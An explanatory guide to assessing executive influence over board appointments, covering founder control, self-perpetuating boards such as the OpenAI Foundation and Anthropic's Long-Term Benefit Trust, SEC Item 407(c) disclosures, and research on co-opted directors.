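When the executive also controls the vote, the later checks cannot establish whether the directors could stop the executive, but they can help show how much advice and restraint the executive accepts. For example, Meta's independent nominating committee can refuse to recommend a candidate. This is a real power day to day, but it lasts only as long as Zuckerberg is willing to keep electing directors who respect the committee's decisions.

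When a founder holds the votes, some of the usual measures become almost useless. Zuckerberg has been Meta's chief executive since 2004 and Musk has been SpaceX's since 2002, and every other director at both companies joined later. Co-option is therefore as high as it can be at both, however the directors behave. A director's ties to the founder still matter, but a director without them may still depend on the founder's votes to keep the seat.

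A founder who controls the votes can also remove a critic more easily. At SpaceX, Musk can remove any other director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, and he doesn't have to call a meeting or give notice. Directors who know this may stay quiet, so a lack of open conflict is poor evidence that they agree with him. An assessor can learn even less from contested elections, since a challenger has no chance of winning and little reason to run. Vote totals that exclude the founder's votes are a better guide to what the other shareholders think of the board.

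The standard for undue influence also needs adjusting when a founder has enough votes to reverse the choice of a director. Replacing one director with a more independent one may then change little, so the realistic comparison is often with a different share structure. At a company where the chief executive has a large stake but not a majority, as Musk has had at Tesla, the other shareholders can still win a vote, so how the board chose its directors matters much more.

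## Check whether the board appoints its own successors

Some organizations have no shareholders who could vote a director out. Many American charities, foundations and private universities have a self-perpetuating board, whose sitting members choose their own successors. Managers of companies with scattered shareholders have often done something similar in practice, but on a self-perpetuating board it is the official procedure.

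A board that appoints its own successors can control a very large business. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the AI company OpenAI, held interests in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, an assessor has to judge undue influence by whether it harms the organization's stated purpose.

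### Who fills vacancies and who can sue

In a nonprofit without voting members, the remaining directors usually fill a vacancy by majority vote, and nobody outside the board has to approve their choice. Some bylaws let an outside body, such as a church or a city government, fill certain seats. A chief executive can suggest candidates, and can also vote on them if he or she sits on the board.

Few people can sue over a charity board's misconduct. Fellow directors generally can, but donors and the people the charity serves usually cannot. The main outside check is the state attorney general, who acts for the public and can demand documents, oppose the sale of charitable assets, and ask a court to remove directors or recover misused money. But attorneys general don't choose the directors, and they supervise far more charities than their staff can watch closely.

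A 2002 dispute over the trust that supports the Milton Hershey School, a Pennsylvania boarding school for poor children, tested these powers. The trust held about 77% of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company, and its self-perpetuating board decided to sell the stake. Many people near the factory feared for their jobs, and the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. He persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the board gave up the plan. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from share prices that his intervention had cost the trust about $850 million. If they are right, Fisher left the schoolchildren he was supposed to protect worse off in order to please local voters.

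Fisher's office also negotiated reforms with the trust in 2002 but agreed to replace them with weaker ones the next year. The school's alumni association sued to restore the originals, but in 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that the association had no right to bring the case. A 2016 settlement with the attorney general's office limited directors to ten years' service. Term limits make it harder for directors to entrench themselves, but the remaining directors still choose the replacements.

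### How quickly a board can drift

A chief executive can gain a friendly majority on such a board without breaking any rules. Imagine a board of nine, none of them the chief executive's choice at first. One director leaves each year, and the chief executive's preferred candidate gets the seat 70% of the time. Call those directors allies. The expected number of allies after *n* years is 0.7*n*, and a majority is five, so an expected majority takes

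5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 7.1 years.

The chance that allies hold at least five seats is 17% after five years, 65% after seven and 90% after nine.

This calculation assumes that the longest-serving director always leaves first, that each choice is independent of the others, and that allies remain allies. Changing the first two assumptions alters the result considerably.

| Change to the model | Average wait for five allies |
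|---|---|
| None | About 7 years |
| Each ally already on the board raises the next candidate's chance by 5 percentage points | About 6 years |
| Directors leave in random order, so allies sometimes leave too | About 11 years |

The second row takes into account that allies vote on the remaining seats. Once they have a majority and vote together, they can fill every later vacancy with another ally. In the third row, a chief executive who can keep allies and ease out critics gets back to about seven years, which suggests that influence over who leaves can matter as much as influence over who joins.

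The 70% success rate matters too. After nine years every seat has changed hands, and the expected number of allies levels off at nine times the success rate. If the rate is below about 56%, that number never reaches the five needed for a majority, although chance may still produce one temporarily. An assessor can rarely estimate the rate precisely. If the chief executive's candidate won seven of the last ten vacancies, the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%.

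### OpenAI before November 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control after the organization set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were the academic Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

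The board was that small partly because its members could not agree on new ones. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarizes New York Times reporting that the directors had been fighting for over a year, including about who should replace departed colleagues. Unfilled vacancies can hurt a chief executive as well as help one. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" to Altman.

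In October 2023 Altman tried to get Toner off the board. She had co-written a research paper that criticized some of OpenAI's safety practices, and Altman was concerned about how this would look while federal regulators were investigating the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) cites people familiar with the directors' thinking, who said that he misrepresented directors' views to one another, suggesting that others already agreed she should resign. A spokesperson for OpenAI said this account differed significantly from Altman's memory of the conversations. But Bloomberg's sources said he later offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

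The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that Toner's seat mattered much more than the paper. Without her, the three insiders would have outnumbered the two remaining outsiders and could have chosen her replacement, then every later director. The arithmetic is correct and shows how much faster drift can be on a small, divided board than on a board of nine. But the argument about Altman's motive is speculation, and it assumes that the insiders would have voted together. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported Toner's departure, yet within weeks he voted to dismiss Altman.

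### Altman's dismissal and return

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. More of their reasons came out in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. In the 2026 trial, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The testimony is still useful, although both sides had reasons to present events selectively.

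Toner testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). McCauley similarly testified that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had relied heavily on material from another executive, Mira Murati, and acknowledged in his deposition that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

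Altman denied on the stand that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had described their reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

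The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep him out. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Sutskever changed sides and later testified that he had done so to keep the company from being destroyed. According to Local News Matters (2026), Altman testified that one of his main conditions for returning was that the old directors be replaced by a board that "would work with me." Fortune (2023) reported that the old directors were meanwhile vetting their own candidates.

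Text messages released at the trial record how the next directors were chosen. On November 21 Altman discussed candidates with executives at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to two of them because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Altman proposed D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and those three became the new board.

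Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed Microsoft influencing a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Both accounts may be right, since a board that depends on an investor's money can find it hard to refuse that investor's advice even when it is free to do so.

Altman had a lot of influence over the new board, but he had to compromise. He gave up his own seat for several months. The outgoing directors had pushed to keep D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman was also visibly unenthusiastic about Summers, telling the Microsoft executives he would accept him because "i want to save this". The episode resembles the bargaining that Hermalin and Weisbach modeled, except that Altman's bargaining power came mostly from the employees.

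The new board then had to judge the old one's decision. OpenAI (2023) set up a committee of Taylor and Summers to oversee WilmerHale's review. In March 2024, after the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman, gave him back his seat and elected three more directors. WilmerHale's mixed findings are evidence against a whitewash, but Altman had proposed both committee members as directors, and a committee without that connection would have been more convincing.

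### Who appoints OpenAI's directors now

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan, according to Delaware News (2025). In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit still controls it.

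The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes how the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls who sits on the company's board. The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives its own board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ends this right. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

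The notice requirement doesn't cover ordinary appointments to either board. An attorney general would therefore get advance warning if the Foundation wanted to give up its power to appoint, but not if the chief executive's allies gradually filled the Foundation's own board.

The two boards also overlap. The agreement requires the chair of the Foundation's safety committee to stay off the company's board, and it gave the Foundation a year to have at least one more director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The rest may sit on both, so the company's directors may hold a majority on the board that can remove them. In May 2026 the Foundation's board had eight members, including Altman. Only he and D'Angelo had been on it before November 2023. At the trial Musk's lawyer pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both organizations and asked whether he could fire himself. Altman eventually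 answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." He had one vote of eight, so the other directors could have dismissed him if they agreed.

Later appointments don't fit a simple story of drift. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining OpenAI's boards in July. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, Сизов (2026) quotes Christiano's warning that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A chief executive looking only for loyal directors would probably have avoided someone who said that in public. Christiano can't outvote the rest of the board alone, but the safety committee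 can halt a model's release, so his seat carries some power.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, another AI company, gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect and remove some of its directors. The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created a special class of stock that gives the Trust this power, and the number of directors it could elect rose as set dates passed and the company met funding milestones. When the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority.

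The Trust's existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company puts it. That phrase could mean anything from a courtesy call to heavy influence. In the worst case, if one trustee left each year and the company's favorite got the seat 70% of the time, its favorites would take about four years on average to gain a majority of three. Executives would still need those trustees to appoint friendly directors, which would take longer.

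Unlike a typical charity's board, the Trust answers to outsiders who can change its terms. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes terms under which a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. The power to amend was meant as a failsafe in case the trustees acted badly, but it also means the Trust can't restrain stockholders if enough of them agree to overrule it.

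Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public have made it clearer who controls the company. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special Class F share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Trust, which will gain control only once enough founders have left. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), a report on the filing, also put founder control first.

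So the Trust may appoint most of the directors while the founders keep final control, much as founders with high-vote shares do at other companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are both founders, so for now some of the executives whom the board oversees belong to the group that can overrule the Trust. An assessor should give the Trust's majority less weight than if only outside investors could overrule the trustees. The Trust could become much more important after the founders leave, unless someone weakens it first.

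### Insulation from shareholders and its cost

The main reason to keep shareholders from choosing directors is that they may want something other than the organization's mission. Directors who owe their seats to investors may find it hard to delay a profitable product that seems unsafe. McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure when she joined, because it was designed to resist pressure from investors. She added that the structure depended on the organization's leaders keeping the board informed.

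OpenAI's experience suggests that shareholders can keep their influence even without votes. In 2023, its employees and largest investor couldn't vote for directors, but the company couldn't easily survive without them. The board didn't face a formal election, yet it lost most of its members within days of dismissing the chief executive. Legal independence is more useful to a board that can keep the organization running after such a dismissal, for example because it has a credible successor ready and has explained its reasons to the staff.

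The drawback of insulation is that nobody outside can correct a board that has slowly become too friendly with executives. Attorneys general are a poor substitute for voters because they mostly act on legal breaches and major transactions, and choosing friendly directors is neither. They can still achieve a lot when a transaction gives them leverage. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. The group thinks the most important is a requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. But the Foundation's board still chooses the directors who have to carry out that duty.

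An organization can stay insulated from shareholders and still let outsiders fill some board seats. Suppose an outside body chose four of the nine directors in the drift model, and the chief executive had no influence over that body. The chief executive would then need allies in all five of the other seats for a majority. At a 70% success rate, the chance of this at any given time would be about 17%, compared with 90% when the board fills all nine seats itself.

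## Trace how each director was chosen

Board elections are usually uncontested, so directors are effectively chosen before the vote. For each director, an assessor can try to find out how the seat opened, who first suggested this person, whom else the board considered and who could have rejected the choice. American companies must publish some of this information, but most omit the most useful part.

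### What companies must disclose

Nasdaq has a rule much like the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 requirement for an independent nominating committee, but it also lets a company's independent directors choose nominees in a separate vote instead. The New York exchange expects the committee's charter to give the committee sole authority to hire and dismiss any director search firm. Neither exchange bars the committee from asking the chief executive to suggest candidates or comment on other people's suggestions. Nearly every large listed company, apart from controlled companies, can now say that independent directors chose its nominees, so an assessor learns little from that statement.

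An SEC rule from 2003, Item 407(c) of Regulation S-K, is more helpful. Regulation S-K lists what public companies must disclose, and eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* has the current text. For each new nominee who isn't an executive, the company must state in its proxy statement which kind of person or firm recommended the nominee:

- a shareholder
- a non-management director
- the chief executive
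- another executive
- a search firm
- some other source, which the company must specify.

A company that pays anyone to find or evaluate candidates must also describe what they did. If a shareholder with more than 5% of the votes recommended a candidate by the deadline, and both the shareholder and the candidate consent, the company must name them and disclose whether the committee nominated the candidate. Item 407(c) does not require companies to disclose any other rejected candidates.

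The company has to give only the category of the recommender, not the name, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Relating to Director Nomination Process*. Critics of the original proposal had warned that naming recommenders would have a "chilling effect on the search process". But the SEC did try to close one loophole, so if a chief executive asks a search firm to look at someone and the firm then recommends that person, the company is supposed to list both the executive and the firm as sources.

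The rule was still in force in August 2026. The SEC proposed large changes to pay disclosure that November, but existing requirements stay in effect in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The SEC is also reviewing the rest of Regulation S-K. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, the SEC's chair mentioned a suggestion that companies be free to omit anything immaterial. If that were adopted, a company could argue that shareholders don't need to know who recommended a director.

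A company that appoints a director between annual meetings announces it in a short filing called a Form 8-K, which almost never gives the source of the recommendation. The source should appear in the first proxy statement that asks shareholders to elect the new director, which on a staggered board can be up to three years after the director joined. Companies don't have to repeat it in later proxy statements, so tracing a board of nine may mean finding nine old ones.

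### Shivdasani and Yermack on the years before the reforms

The best-known evidence that it matters who chooses directors comes from the 1990s, when chief executives could still sit on nominating committees. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied appointments at Fortune 500 companies. Yermack (2002), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, reports that the sample had 766 outside directors whose appointments appeared in proxy statements between 1994 and 1996. The sample excluded financial companies and electric utilities, which tended to have large boards full of local executives.

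Shivdasani and Yermack counted a chief executive as involved in choosing directors if the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee. They divided the new outside directors into independent ones and "grey" ones, who had a disclosed conflict of interest. A grey director might have a consulting contract with the company, work for a firm that did significant business with it, be related to a top manager, or sit on another board with the chief executive. In the slightly smaller sample that Yermack used later, 127 of 734 directors were grey.

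Companies whose chief executives were involved in selection appointed fewer independent directors and more grey ones. Share prices also reacted significantly less favorably to independent appointments when the chief executive was involved. In an earlier version of the paper, Shivdasani and Yermack (1998) also reported that these independent appointees were more likely to sit on many other boards, which presumably left them less time for this one.

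The price reactions are the more interesting result because all the directors being compared counted as independent. Investors apparently valued that independence less when the chief executive had helped choose the director. But a company that leaves its chief executive on the nominating committee probably has other weaknesses, and investors may have been reacting to those. The measure is also crude, since a chief executive who stayed off the committee could still have proposed every candidate. This error would usually make the two groups look more alike than they were, so the true difference may have been larger.

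Companies were already taking chief executives off nominating committees in the 1990s, and the 2003 listing rules removed most of the rest. Shivdasani and Yermack's test is therefore of little use to an assessor today, except at companies exempt from the rules.

### Who recommends directors now

Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, used the Item 407(c) disclosures to see what had replaced the old arrangement. They found the source of only 5,590 (27%) of the 20,746 independent directors who joined American boards between 2010 and 2019. About 59% of the companies never disclosed a source for any director.

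Of the directors with a disclosed source, search firms had recommended 42%, independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or another executive about 20%. Most of the rest got their seats through a merger, a spin-off or an agreement with a large shareholder, so nobody had recommended them in the usual sense.

| New directors recommended by | Search firm | Independent directors | Chief executive or other executive |
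|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 38% | 30% | 24% |
| Had never sat on a public company's board | 31% | 45% | 49% |
| Had overlapped with a board member at another company | 26% | 42% | 30% |
| Of those, had overlapped with an executive of the company | 70% | 49% | 84% |
| Later had more than 20% of votes cast against them at least once | 8% | 14% | 20% |

A board might accept an executive's candidate because the chief executive knows impressive people whom the other directors don't, or because the chief executive wants loyal directors and has the power to get them. Ferri and colleagues favor the second explanation. The executives' candidates had no more executive experience than the independent directors' candidates, and they had smaller professional networks. Executives' candidates were also more common where the chief executive chaired the board.

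The figures on past ties support this less than they seem to. Multiplying the third and fourth rows of the table gives the share of all directors in each group who had overlapped with an executive, which is about 25% for the executives' candidates, 21% for the independent directors' and 18% for the search firms'. These differences are fairly small. About a third of the executives' candidates had no close professional link to anyone on the board. They could have been strangers, or friends whose ties don't show up in employment records.

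The voting results are better evidence. Shareholders tend to vote against directors who side with management on issues investors care about, and they voted against the executives' candidates more often. These directors had been no less popular on other boards where they had served earlier, which suggests that how they joined this board, or something about the board itself, changed their behavior. After adjusting for differences between companies, Ferri and colleagues still found that search-firm directors faced less opposition than the others. Some of the gap between the executives' candidates and the independent directors' candidates may reflect the kinds of companies they joined.

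### What to make of a missing source

Companies have little reason to fear the disclosure rule. Ferri and colleagues found only about a dozen SEC letters in ten years asking a company to supply a missing source, and the only consequence was that the company had to supply it. People in the industry told them that most institutional investors didn't know the rule existed. Investors who know about it could ask for fuller disclosure through a shareholder proposal. But in September 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that makes companies include such proposals in their proxy materials, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains.

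When a company doesn't disclose who recommended a director, it was sometimes the chief executive. In May 2018 the SEC asked Natus Medical, a medical device company, who had recommended a nominee named Weiss. Two days later the company disclosed that its chief executive had brought him to the committee's attention. There is also some evidence of a pattern. Companies that disclosed some sources but not others were about 6 percentage points more likely to omit the source for a director who had overlapped with one of their executives.

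But it would be a mistake to read much into one omission, because most companies omit most sources. Suppose chief executives really recommend 25% of new directors, and companies disclose the source for 20% of those and 30% of everyone else. The chance that the chief executive recommended a director whose source is missing is then

(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.7) ≈ 28%,

which is hardly more than the 25% the assessor started with. A company that normally discloses its sources and leaves out just one deserves more suspicion.

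Some disclosures appear to say where a director's name came from but don't. Ferri and colleagues found about 1,500 cases where the company said its nominating committee had recommended the director to the board. The committee always does that, no matter who first suggested the person, so the researchers counted these sources as undisclosed.

### Search firms, connections and cheerful analysts

Evidence is mixed on whether a search firm's involvement is a good sign. In *Who Chooses Board Members?*, Akyol and Cohen (2013) found that companies using search firms to find directors paid their chief executives more. Companies with independent directors found by search firms were also less likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor results and more likely to make acquisitions, which had abnormally low returns. To help separate cause from correlation, they used each company's distance from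 search firms, since companies near one should be more likely to hire it. This works only if distance has no other connection with the outcomes studied, but search firms cluster in big cities, where pay may be higher anyway.

The bigger problem is that Akyol and Cohen may have misidentified the sources. They assigned at least one source to each of 5,219 directors who joined between 2004 and 2008. Ferri and colleagues checked 500 appointments from 2004 at the same group of companies and found that only 40% had a disclosed source. They concluded that Akyol and Cohen had filled the gaps from general descriptions of how a company recruits directors, which often don't match what happened in a particular case. If so, the study's findings may be more about companies that mention search firms than about directors whom search firms found.

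Search firms seem to widen the pool somewhat. About a third of their candidates had been chief executive of a public company, compared with about a fifth of candidates from other sources. But 82% of the search firms' candidates had still either overlapped with a board member or shared a contact with one. Ferri and colleagues report that Cai, Nguyen and Walkling (2022) found such links for more than 80% of new independent directors generally. These links are therefore normal, and they can be useful, since a director who has worked with a candidate knows things that an interview won't reveal.

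The findings in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, by Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, are harder to explain innocently. They studied brokerage analysts who later joined the board of a company they had covered. The analysts' published recommendations on whether to buy a company's shares provide a rare written record of what a director thought of the company before joining its board. About 82% of their recommendations had been "buy" or "strong buy". Analysts are generally optimistic, so that number alone doesn't prove much. But the ones who got board seats were overly optimistic, and also worse at their jobs than other analysts. All of them met the official definition of independence.

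Few directors are former analysts, so the finding may not apply to most boards. An assessor can still use the same method by looking for public statements a director made about the company and its chief executive before joining the board.

### Compare the choice with the alternatives

All of this evidence concerns people who were appointed. Knowing who else a board could have chosen helps show what it wanted. Isil Erel, Léa Stern, Chenhao Tan and Michael Weisbach tried to identify these alternatives in *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning* (2021).

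1. They gave algorithms information about past directors and the companies and boards they joined.
2. The algorithms learned to predict how much support a new director would later get in shareholder votes.
3. For later appointments, the researchers put together a pool of realistic alternatives, made up of people who had joined the board of a smaller company nearby at about the same time. These people were evidently willing to serve, and would probably have accepted a seat at a bigger company.
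4. They compared the director's actual results with how the people in the pool did on the boards they joined.

Directors who the algorithm predicted would do badly did perform poorly compared with the pool, so companies could, in principle, have predicted this too. Compared with the people the algorithm rated more highly, these directors were more likely to be men, held more directorships and had larger networks. Companies with weaker governance were more likely to choose them.

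A board might choose a predictably unpopular director for several reasons. It may have known something good about the person that the data left out. Better candidates may have said no. Or the people choosing may have wanted something other than a director shareholders would like, such as an easy colleague for the chief executive. Shareholder votes are also a narrow measure of performance, because shareholders can't see whether a director gives good advice or asks awkward questions.

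One appointment can't separate these explanations, but several might. Suppose a company has filled six seats under its chief executive, and each time about 20% of the realistic candidates had once worked with that chief executive. Four of the six people appointed had. If such ties had played no part, the chance of getting four or more would be about 2%. The ties therefore probably mattered, though perhaps only because the board trusted people it knew something about. The next step is to check how the four have done as directors. If they attract more opposition than the passed-over candidates do on other boards, loyalty becomes the more likely explanation.

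An assessor who tries this should choose the trait before looking at the appointees, because almost any six people will have something unusual in common.

### Where the trail goes cold

A chief executive can shape a board without recommending anybody. Suppose a search firm lists 12 good candidates, four of whom the chief executive would find agreeable. If the committee is equally likely to pick any of them, the chance of an agreeable director is 33%. If the chief executive first privately gets six of the other eight dropped, the chance rises to 67%. In both cases, the company will truthfully report that a search firm recommended the new director.

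A search firm may favor candidates who suit management without being asked, because it also recruits executives and has a reason to please the managers who give it that work. Even if the committee signs the contract, the chief executive may have suggested the firm and helped write the job description. A requirement such as "experience running a company of similar size" can rule out most of the likely critics before anyone proposes a candidate.

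Executives can also influence selection through other people. A chief executive might mention a friend to a director, who then recommends the friend. The SEC wants companies to disclose the roles of both the chief executive and the director, but a company that doesn't is unlikely to get caught. Independent directors who owe their own seats to the chief executive may also favor the candidates the chief executive would choose, without being told to. Ferri and colleagues therefore regard their 20% as a lower bound on executives' influence.

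Outsiders can sometimes see how directors were chosen. In 2011 Hewlett-Packard's nominating committee let the new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join a special committee to find directors. The committee picked four people with professional ties to him, and investors criticized the board heavily. More often the evidence is in committee minutes, early lists of candidates and private messages, which outsiders see only if a lawsuit makes them public, as happened with Altman's texts about OpenAI's board.

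### A record sheet for one appointment

It helps to fill in the same sheet for every director and mark anything unknown. In this invented example, Karen Doyle has joined the board of Northfield Pumps, whose chief executive is Paul Stritch.

| Question | What the assessor found | Where | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the seat open? | A director left two years before the usual retirement age, with no reason given | Form 8-K | Some; ask whether he had disagreed with Stritch |
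| Who formally chose Doyle? | A committee of three independent directors | Proxy statement | Very little; the exchange requires it |
| Who recommended her? | "A third-party search firm" | First proxy statement after she joined | Some, but others may have been involved |
| Who picked the search firm? | Unknown; the charter gives the committee the power | Committee charter | None yet |
| Does the firm do other work for management? | It recruited the finance chief two years ago | Press release | Some |
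| Had Doyle worked with Stritch? | Yes, they overlapped for four years at another company | Their biographies | A little; such ties are common |
| Had she praised him or the company? | Nothing found | News search | Very little |
| Who else did the committee consider? | Unknown | Not public | None yet |
| Did Stritch see the list before the committee did? | Unknown | Not public | Potentially decisive |

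The past tie should change the assessment only slightly, even though it looks like the most damaging entry. In Ferri and colleagues' data, such ties were about 1.4 times as common among executives' candidates as among search firms'. An assessor who had put the chance that Stritch was behind the recommendation at 20% should now put it at about 26%. The search firm's other work and the unexplained early departure might justify going a little higher. For now, the assessor should record "influence possible, not shown" on the sheet, and can then ask the committee's chair who first mentioned Doyle and whether Stritch objected to anyone else.

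## Count the directors who joined after the chief executive

An assessor can find out when directors joined even if the company doesn't disclose who recommended them. Co-option is the share of a board's directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. Coles and colleagues proposed it as a rough measure of how far a chief executive has captured the board, because chief executives usually have at least some say in appointments made during their tenure.

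### Four ways to count

Coles and colleagues use two basic scores, both of which run from 0 to 1:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive ÷ all directors

tenure-weighted co-option = those directors' combined years on the board ÷ all directors' combined years

Suppose a board has ten seats. Six directors joined after the chief executive and have served 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years. The other four joined before the chief executive and have served 8, 9, 11 and 12 years. Co-option is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60, while tenure-weighted co-option is 17 ÷ 57, or about 0.30.

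The weighted score is lower because directors who joined after the chief executive have served for less time than those who were already there. The weighting is based on the assumption that directors gain influence over the years, which is reasonable for ordinary discussions. But a new director's vote counts as much as a long-serving one's, so the six later arrivals could block a dismissal even though the weighted score is only 0.30. The weighted score is better at showing how much a board relies on a few veterans. If the director with 12 years' service retired and a newcomer took the seat, the score would rise from 0.30 to 0.38.

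Residual co-option adjusts for the chief executive's time in office. Coles and colleagues fitted a line that predicts co-option from years in office, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The averages and spreads they report imply that the line is roughly

predicted co-option = 0.20 + 0.033 × years in office.

If the chief executive in the example has been in office for six years, the prediction is 0.40 and the residual is +0.20, which means that two more directors than usual joined after the chief executive.

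Non-co-opted independence is the share of board seats held by independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office. If four directors on a ten-seat board joined before then, and three are independent while the fourth is a retired executive of the company, the score is 0.30. The directors counted in the score don't owe their seats to the chief executive, and they often took part in hiring him or her.

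### What Coles and colleagues found

The study covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. On average, directors who joined after the chief executive held 47% of the seats. Independent directors held 69% of the seats, and independent directors who joined before the chief executive held about 35%, so about half of the independent directors had joined afterwards. Independent directors' share of the seats hardly changed the longer a chief executive stayed, but more and more of them were later arrivals, which a count of independent directors alone would not show.

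The main results compare boards whose co-option scores differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary. The standard deviation was 0.32, or about three seats out of ten.

| Outcome | Co-option one standard deviation higher | Co-option of 1 instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's annual pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 | 22% higher |
| How much the chief executive's wealth moves with the share price | 12% less, but possibly by chance | 38% less, but possibly by chance |
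| Spending on buildings, equipment and other fixed assets | 3% higher | 10% higher |

The most striking result was for turnover-performance sensitivity, or how much more likely a chief executive is to be dismissed when the company does badly. Coles and colleagues measured performance as the company's share return over the past year, minus the market's. Dismissal was about two-thirds less sensitive to performance when co-option was one standard deviation above average than when it was average. On boards where every director had joined after the chief executive, the link between performance and dismissal almost disappeared.

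These chief executives' higher pay is hard to defend as compensation for extra risk, because their wealth depended on the share price no more than other chief executives' did, and perhaps less. The investment result is harder to interpret, because Coles and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra spending was wasteful. The result also disappeared when they compared companies within the same industry instead of following each company over time.

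Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were also associated with weak monitoring. On boards with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive, the chief executive's pay was lower and dismissal depended more on results. The overall share of independent directors explained little about pay or dismissal, which may be why earlier research found so little evidence that independent boards monitor better.

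### The test built on the 2002 rules

Co-option may not cause any of these patterns. A successful chief executive may earn more and also stay long enough to see most of the board replaced. Coles and colleagues therefore studied a rise in co-option unrelated to the chief executive's success. It came from the stock exchange rules of 2002, which required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies without a majority added independent directors, who joined after the sitting chief executive.

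Other reforms arrived at about the same time and may have affected pay and dismissals directly, so the researchers had to remove their effect:

1. At companies that already had an independent majority, they measured how much the link between co-option and pay changed after 2002. They attributed this change to the other reforms.
2. At companies that had to add independent directors, they measured the link after 2002.
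3. They subtracted the change in step 1 from the link in step 2, which should leave the effect of co-option itself.

They did the same for the other outcomes. The pay result held up well. The dismissal result was in the same direction but only weakly significant, and the investment estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

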